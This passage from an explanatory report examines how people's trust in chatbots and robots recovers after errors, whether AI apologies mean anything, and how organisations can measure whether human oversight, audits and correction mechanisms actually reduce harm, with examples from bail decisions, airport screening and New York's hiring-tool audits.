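When participants chose the explanation, they said about half of the time that they valued knowing what had gone wrong. When they rejected it, about one in eight complained of excuses or shifted blame. In the gender case, the chatbot had blamed biases in its training data, and some participants felt that this let it off too lightly. The experiment measured which apology people preferred, not how much they trusted the chatbot. It had no version without an apology, so it cannot show that apologising was better than simply correcting the mistake.

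A sequence of successes and failures shows more clearly how trust changes. In *Building and Repairing Trust in Chatbots*, Mou, Ye and Ma (2026) had 132 Chinese students play an investment game with advice from a chatbot that research assistants were secretly impersonating. In each of seven rounds, students decided how many of 100 virtual coins to invest, saw the result, then rated their trust in the chatbot from 0 to 10. The researchers arranged for everyone to lose in rounds four and six.

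Average trust fell from 8.2 to 6.2 after the first loss, rose to 7.3 in the next round, fell to 5.5 after the second loss and ended at 7.1. Half of the students had a chatbot that called them "friend", and the other half had one that called them "master" and acted like a servant. After the first loss, trust fell by 1.5 points with the friend and 2.6 with the servant. After the researchers allowed for differences such as age and sex, the chatbot's role accounted for about 4% of the variation in the size of the fall (a partial η² of 0.042), which is a fairly small effect. According to the paper's summary, the friendly chatbot also helped to repair trust, but the amount of trust that students regained did not differ significantly between the two groups.

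*WSM-Aware HRI* (2026) summarises earlier experiments in which apologies, explanations and promises became less effective at restoring trust as a robot kept failing. Trust fell more sharply after a broken promise than after simpler attempts at repair. In a study of repeated failures described in *When Robots Say No*, no strategy returned trust to its original level, although the robot may have failed again too soon for trust to recover.

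### Trust regained and trust deserved

Most of these experiments measure whether people trust a machine again, but not whether they should. An organisation has regained trust when people rely on it or its system again, but it deserves that trust only if the system now works well enough and the organisation is honest about the system's limits.

The investment game separates the two unusually well. The researchers fixed the results in advance, so both chatbots had the same record, but the friendly one lost less trust after the first failure. Designers of a real product could use friendliness in the same way to keep customers who ought to leave.

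Unearned trust can do measurable damage. Suppose an AI tool gives wrong advice in 10% of cases, and staff follow its advice 60% of the time, whether it is right or wrong. In 100 cases, they would accept six wrong answers. If a warm apology raised that rate to 80% and nobody fixed the fault, they would accept eight. Explanations can also inflate misplaced confidence, depending on their design and timing, as *Trust Formation, Error Impact, and Repair in Human–AI Financial Advisory* notes.

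Conversely, if the benefits office fixed its score and its review process but did nothing else, honest households might stay too afraid to claim support they are entitled to. They would lose money because they still did not trust the office, even though it now deserved their trust.

The content of a message matters as well as its tone. *Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery* (2025) gives sample messages for a robot that has delivered something to the wrong room. In one, the robot apologises and promises to make sure it won't happen again. In another, it explains that a smudge on its cameras confused it and that a staff member has cleaned the lens. People can check this explanation, and if it is true, it gives them a reason to trust the robot, whereas the promise gives no sign that anyone has done anything about the error.

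### Can an AI apologise?

A chatbot can produce the words of an apology, but whether it can apologise depends on what an apology is. Ashktorab and colleagues set out twelve features of the philosopher Nick Smith's ideal, which he calls a categorical apology. The person apologising gives an accurate account of the facts, accepts blame and has the standing to do so, names each harm and the principle that makes it wrong, and addresses the victim as a moral equal. They also commit to reform, mean what they say and feel appropriate emotions such as guilt. An apology may lack some of these features, but the more it lacks, the less it is worth. A recorded apology for a long telephone wait, for example, has very few of them.

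A chatbot can describe the facts and name the harm, sometimes better than a company's lawyers would, but it falls short on standing, commitment and sincerity. Véliz (2021) argues in *Moral zombies* that algorithms cannot be morally responsible because they cannot feel. She claims that one needs to have experienced pain to understand what it means to cause it. She concedes that nobody can prove that algorithms feel nothing, but puts the burden of proof on those who believe they do. The philosophers Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders, by contrast, hold that artificial agents can be moral agents without having minds.

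Asking a model about its motives would not settle this. *From Apology to Action* (2026) had language models play thousands of games with one another, decide whether to apologise and choose a reason from a list that included remorse, politeness and future advantage. The paper rightly treats these choices as the models' stated explanations, not as evidence of their actual motives.

Even a chatbot that felt remorse would have trouble committing to reform. When it promises not to repeat a mistake, it usually has no control over its next update, its instructions or what it will retain from the conversation. The company decides these. The company can also pay compensation, which a chatbot can't do because it has no money.

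Companies don't feel guilt either, but they consist of people who can, and who can make commitments that bind the organisation. OpenAI's chief strategy officer could apologise in Sydney for the company's slow response because he could speak for it and its staff could change how it notifies victims. Many users seem to see responsibility similarly. When Ashktorab and colleagues asked whether chatbots were responsible for their actions, the average answer was 2.5 on a seven-point scale, and in about 31% of the explanations, participants pointed to the people who make, control or use them.

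A chatbot's "sorry" can still be useful as politeness. One of the smart-home designers interviewed in *From Rights to Rites* called a product's apology "a cultural gesture", which seems about right when the mistake is a wrong booking time. After a serious wrong, a chatbot's apology may be insulting, and it can also obscure who ought to apologise. A company statement is not necessarily better, since some statements after AI incidents are denials.

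The benefits office therefore should not have software write to the 490 honest households in its own voice. Its director could sign a letter that admits the office stopped their payments without first hearing their side, explains who approved this and how irregular wages led to wrong scores, and lists what has changed. The letter should also tell each household how much the office will repay and when, and offer a meeting. The software firm could apologise separately for the fault in its score. Sending caseworkers to apologise on the office's behalf would put them in much the same position as the teachers in Dhaka, who faced anger over a method others had chosen.

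## How can we tell whether an oversight or correction mechanism works?

The benefits office could truthfully list every change it has made in its letter of apology without showing that the next honest household is any less likely to have its payments wrongly stopped. Suppose a second caseworker now checks every flag. The office could use a rota and training records to prove that the check exists, but to show that it reduces harm, the office would have to compare how many payments it wrongly stops with and without the check.

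### When an overseer adds more errors than she removes

Suppose an AI makes 10,000 yes-or-no decisions and gets 500 wrong. An overseer corrects 40% of the errors, which leaves 300. She also overrides 3% of the 9,500 correct decisions, which creates 285 new errors. The total is now 585, more than the 500 errors the AI made on its own. If she overrode only 1% of the correct decisions, she would create 95 errors and the total would be 395.

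She breaks even when she creates 200 errors, the same number she removes, which happens at a wrongful override rate of 200/9,500, or about 2.1%. In general, if the AI's error rate is *e* and she catches a share *c* of its errors, she reduces the total number of errors only if her wrongful override rate is below *ce*/(1 − *e*). This limit gets stricter as the AI improves. If the AI is wrong only 1% of the time and she still catches 40% of its errors, her wrongful override rate has to stay below about 0.4%.

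Telling the overseer to be more suspicious could make things worse. Gaube and colleagues treat monitoring as a signal detection task, in which an overseer gathers cues until they seem strong enough to justify stepping in. If she acts on weaker cues, she will probably catch more errors but also override more correct decisions. If she caught 60% of errors and wrongly overrode 5% of correct decisions, the total would be 675.

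These conclusions can reverse when some errors do more harm than others. Suppose the AI decides which brain scans need urgent attention. Its 500 errors are all missed bleeds, while the overseer's wrongful overrides only cause needless urgent readings. If a needless reading does one unit of harm and a missed bleed does ten, the AI alone does 5,000 units of harm. An overseer who wrongly overrides 3% of correct decisions reduces the harm to 3,285 units, even though the number of errors rises. An overseer can also increase harm while reducing the number of errors. This happens at the 1% rate if each error she creates does three times as much harm as one of the AI's. Counting each AI error as one unit, total harm then rises from 500 units to 585.

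An organisation can find out whether an overseer helps by checking only her overrides, because the AI's other decisions stay the same. If all errors are equally bad, she helps when more than half of her overrides are right. Suppose the AI gets 500 of 10,000 decisions wrong and she corrects 200 of those errors. If she also wrongly overrides 3% of the AI's correct decisions, she makes 485 overrides, of which 41% are right. If she wrongly overrides only 1%, she makes 295, of which 68% are right. A random sample of 200 overrides would usually be enough to show whether she helps, provided that the reviewers can establish the right answer and don't know which answer came from the AI.

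### Comparing the AI, the person and both

A fuller evaluation compares the AI alone, the person alone and the two together. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) reports such a comparison, using a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin. At an arrested person's first hearing, a judge decides whether to release them on a promise to return or to demand cash bail. A scoring tool recommends one or the other based on the person's age and criminal history. The researchers showed the judge this recommendation in a random half of cases.

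The judge's mistakes are hard to count for the same reason as the lender's, because nobody learns how people made to pay bail would have behaved without it. Random assignment gets round this, as an example with invented numbers shows:

| | 1,000 cases without the tool | 1,000 cases with the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Released without bail | 700 | 720 |
| Released and missed court | 140 | 130 |
| Released and came to court | 560 | 590 |

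Mistaken releases fell by 10, and successful releases rose by 30. The two groups were random, so they should contain about the same number of people who would come to court. The 30 extra successful releases therefore mean that the judge demanded needless bail from about 30 fewer people. Adding the 10 fewer mistaken releases, the tool prevented about 40 mistakes, although the total number of mistakes is unknown.

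In the real trial's interim data, which covered 1,891 cases, the tool raised the judge's agreement with its recommendations from about 70% to 75.5%, but did not significantly change the proportion of wrong decisions. A court that measured only agreement could have wrongly concluded that the tool improved decisions.

The tool never decided cases alone, so the researchers could only calculate a range for how well it would have done. It would have performed significantly worse than the judge at predicting missed court dates and new violent crimes, mainly because it would have required bail from more people who didn't need it. The judge was therefore a useful check on the tool, although the tool did little to help the judge. Ben-Michael and colleagues present these results as an illustration of their method because the trial's final data may differ. In *Man and machine*, Dyevre (2026) similarly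 finds that, across courts more widely, AI aids have had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing decisions.

A trial can also be too small to produce a useful result. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* compared physicians with and without an AI assistant, and both groups with the AI alone. The assisted physicians' odds of success were 1.24 times the AI's, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.45 to 3.44, so adding a physician could have helped a lot or done considerable damage. A trial would need about 6,000 cases in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 500 errors per 10,000 decisions to 395.

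Experiments may also underrate overseers by never telling them how their decisions turned out. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* reanalysed the 74 studies in the meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues. People and AI tended to do better together in studies that gave feedback on outcomes. Explaining the AI's advice was associated with better joint performance when people also received feedback, and with worse performance when they didn't. The studies differed in other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive. Still, it gives the benefits office another reason to send appeal results to its caseworkers.

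### Planting errors in real work

An organisation can also slip cases with known answers into an overseer's normal workload. Airports do this with a system called threat image projection, which adds stored images of bombs, guns and knives to X-ray scans of real bags. When a screener spots one, the system immediately reveals that it was a test. Screeners whose monthly results fall below a set standard must retrain, according to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*. Each screener therefore has a detection rate, which the benefits office has never had for its caseworkers.

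The planted cases have to look real. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, warn that some of the planted images have visual flaws or show implausible situations. A screener who spots a planted gun by the odd edge around it might miss a real one. Planting also makes threats less rare, which may keep people alert. If an office measured a good detection rate this way and then stopped planting errors, its staff might become less vigilant.

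The benefits office could give its caseworkers 200 invented files that the score had wrongly flagged. If they cleared 80, their catch rate would be 40%, give or take about 7 percentage points. With only 20 files, the margin would be about 21 points. The office would also need several hundred correctly flagged files to learn how often caseworkers clear a flag they should confirm. It would have to keep the invented files out of the payment system.

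The same method can test a correction, as Reuters did with its two rounds of prompts to Grok.

### Introducing a change in stages

An organisation with many sites can introduce a safeguard at some of them first, preferably in random order, and use the others for comparison. Suppose half of a country's benefits offices start giving households a hearing before stopping their payments. Wrongful stops at those offices fall from 50 per 1,000 decisions to 30. Over the same months, they fall from 50 to 42 at the offices still waiting, because more claimants have found steady work. The hearings therefore account for a fall of about 12 per 1,000, not 20.

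The American hospital group Kaiser Permanente introduced an early-warning system at 19 hospitals in stages between 2016 and 2019. Nurses working remotely reviewed the alerts and contacted the hospital's rapid-response staff when necessary. Escobar and colleagues reported in 2020 that, after adjustment for differences between patients, those whose condition triggered an alert were about 16% less likely to die within 30 days than similar patients at hospitals that did not yet have the system. Deaths are a measure of harm, so they are more informative than a count of alerts. But the study was not a randomised trial, and it doesn't separate the nurses' contribution from the software's.

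### Rehearsing an incident

Serious failures may be too rare for any of these comparisons, so an organisation can simulate one and time the response. In June 2024 the US cybersecurity agency CISA ran an exercise in which more than 50 experts from government and industry worked through an AI security incident. The exercise led to a playbook for sharing information, published in January 2025, which is useful but does not show that anyone would respond faster.

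A more demanding rehearsal would measure how long the response takes. To check OpenAI's 30-minute limits, for example, an evaluator could trigger a realistic alert at three in the morning, without warning the staff on duty, and record when the agents stop. The exercise should also include the later steps, such as finding the right contact at an affected organisation. Rehearsals only cover failures that somebody has thought of, so a good result is weak evidence of how quickly staff would recognise an unfamiliar failure.

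### Measuring the whole repair

An organisation that corrects its model quickly may still take years to pay the people it harmed. Six measures would cover most of the repair cycle:

| Measure | How to calculate it | A common way to get it wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Time to detect | From the first harm to the operator recognising the fault | Starting from the first complaint |
| Time to contain | From detection to the last new harm | Stopping at the release of a fix that may not work |
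| Time to notify | From detection to the affected person receiving a usable warning | Counting an email to the wrong inbox |
| Time to compensate | From the harm to full payment | Leaving out people who are still waiting |
| Recurrence | Repeat failures per 1,000 opportunities to fail | Ignoring changes in how much people use the system |
| Share of injured people reached | People who received full redress, divided by everyone harmed | Dividing by the number who applied |

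Measuring detection time and notification time separately helps show where the delay occurred. In the Medicare case, better monitoring would have helped OpenAI find the break-in sooner, but only a notification rule would have shortened the further wait before OpenAI told Services Australia.

The time it takes to detect a fault can matter more than any later step. If a fault wrongly stops payments to ten more households each week, it affects 520 households when the office takes a year to notice and 80 when it takes eight weeks.

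Averages can leave out the people who wait longest. Suppose the office has paid 300 of its 490 wrongly flagged households in an average of 30 days, while the other 190 have waited a year. It could truthfully report an average of 30 days, so it should also publish how many households are still waiting and how long they have waited.

The share of people reached is the hardest figure to calculate, because the office has to estimate how many it harmed, including those who never complained. It could do this by rechecking a random sample of flagged files in which nobody appealed. If it paid only the 47 households that would win an appeal, it would have reached about 10% of the 490 it harmed.

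### Figures that can mean opposite things

Overrides, appeals and incidents are easy to count, but the counts can't replace these measures. For example, at an override rate of 4%, an overseer overrides 400 of 10,000 decisions. If 300 of those overrides are right, she removes a net 200 errors, but if only 100 are right, she adds a net 200.

The success rate of appeals can fall when access to redress improves. Suppose 100 people appeal an office's decisions and 80 win. The office then shortens the appeal form, 400 people appeal and 200 win. The success rate drops from 80% to 50%, but 120 more people have had a mistake corrected. The same drop could occur if the appeals body became less willing to overrule the office.

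Incident counts can be misleading about repair as well as danger, because databases that rely on news reports may miss internal changes that companies don't announce, as Xiao and colleagues acknowledge. Any of these figures can justify an investigation, but somebody has to examine a sample of cases before drawing a conclusion.

### New York City's audits of hiring tools

An employer can comply with New York City's Local Law 144 without correcting anything. Since July 2023, the law has required employers that use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion to commission an independent audit for race and sex bias every year, publish a summary and notify applicants.

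The main figure in these audits is the impact ratio, which compares groups' success rates. If a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the women's ratio is 0.4/0.5, or 0.8. American regulators treat a ratio below 0.8 as a possible sign of discrimination, but the city's law sets no minimum and does not require employers to fix a biased tool. An employer could publish a ratio of 0.5 every year and keep using the same software without breaking the city's law, though it might be breaking federal discrimination law.

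Few employers published anything at first. In *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 students search 391 employers' websites in late 2023, much as a job seeker would. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. They could not establish how many of the other employers were breaking the law, because employers largely decide for themselves whether it applies to them. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two employers could therefore use identical software and have different duties. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

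Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", meaning outsiders can't tell whether a missing report is a breach. Their sample came largely from employers that hire Cornell University graduates, so the rates may differ for other employers.

The published results looked good, with only nine of 386 impact ratios below 0.8. But employers had reason to publish selectively, because a poor ratio could help someone sue them. In a companion study, several auditors said that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. One employer took down a report that contained two ratios below 0.8.

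Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, examined 116 audits published up to November 2024 and found gaps in them. One gap was missing information about applicants' race or sex. Suppose a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 42 of 100 women, so the ratio of women's selection rate to men's is 0.84. It also selects 6 of 30 applicants whose sex is unknown. If those 30 were all women, the ratio would be 0.74.

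The measure that the audit must report can also fail to match how an employer uses the tool. For software that scores applicants, the audit reports how many in each group scored above the median. An employer that interviews only the top 5% could exclude nearly all women even if half of them scored above the median. Some employers also replaced the old audit with the new one at the same web address, so an outsider who had not saved the old one could not check whether anything had improved.

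Enforcement may become stricter. Wright and colleagues knew of no complaints to the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection when they published their study. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This In New York City* (2026), a law firm's briefing for companies, reports that the department now has a 36-person research and analytics division. In October 2026, the department proposed a rule to stop companies from escaping liability under consumer protection law by blaming their technology. Stricter enforcement of Local Law 144 would probably produce more audits, but it would not by itself make employers correct the problems those audits found. The city would still need to check whether hiring became fairer.

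### Who can check, and what they need to see

A regulator, a university team, an auditor or a tenants' group could evaluate the benefits office, provided the evaluator had no stake in the result and could publish it even if it was unfavorable. New York's auditors must have no financial interest in the outcome, but the employer chooses and pays them and decides whether the report is published. A regulator could avoid this by choosing the auditor, billing the employer and publishing the report itself.

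An independent auditor can achieve little without access to the system. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, point out that New York's rules leave the auditor to work out how to get access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. Employers often can't help, because they rent the software and the vendor holds the model and its training data.

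An evaluator of an overseen AI system would need:

- a record of each AI output made before a person acted on it, alongside the final decision;
- the ability to run current and earlier versions on cases of the evaluator's choosing;
- data on outcomes, complaints and appeals, broken down by group where the law allows;
- contact with a random sample of affected people, including some who never complained;
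- the right to publish without the operator's approval, apart from personal data and details that would help an attacker.

An evaluator with full access to the model would still need the other items. If the software firm handed over its entire fraud-scoring model, the evaluator still wouldn't know whether caseworkers read the files or whether households got their money back. The researchers who studied the attack on Hugging Face saw a great deal of what the agents had done, but their remit did not cover OpenAI's planned corrections.

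Companies can reasonably object that such access exposes personal data and trade secrets. Evaluators could work in a secure room and remove names from the files, as medical researchers often do. The cost is harder to avoid for a small organisation, but an office that can stop people's rent support should be able to afford a review of 200 overrides and a few hundred random files.

Evaluators can also collect some evidence without relying on the operator. According to WilmerHale, New York City's 2026 settlement with the delivery company DoorDash over workers' pay requires a system that lets workers send trip details directly to the city. Households could similarly send an evaluator the letters they receive from the benefits office. The evaluator would then learn of a wrongly stopped payment within days and could check whether the office's own figures included it.
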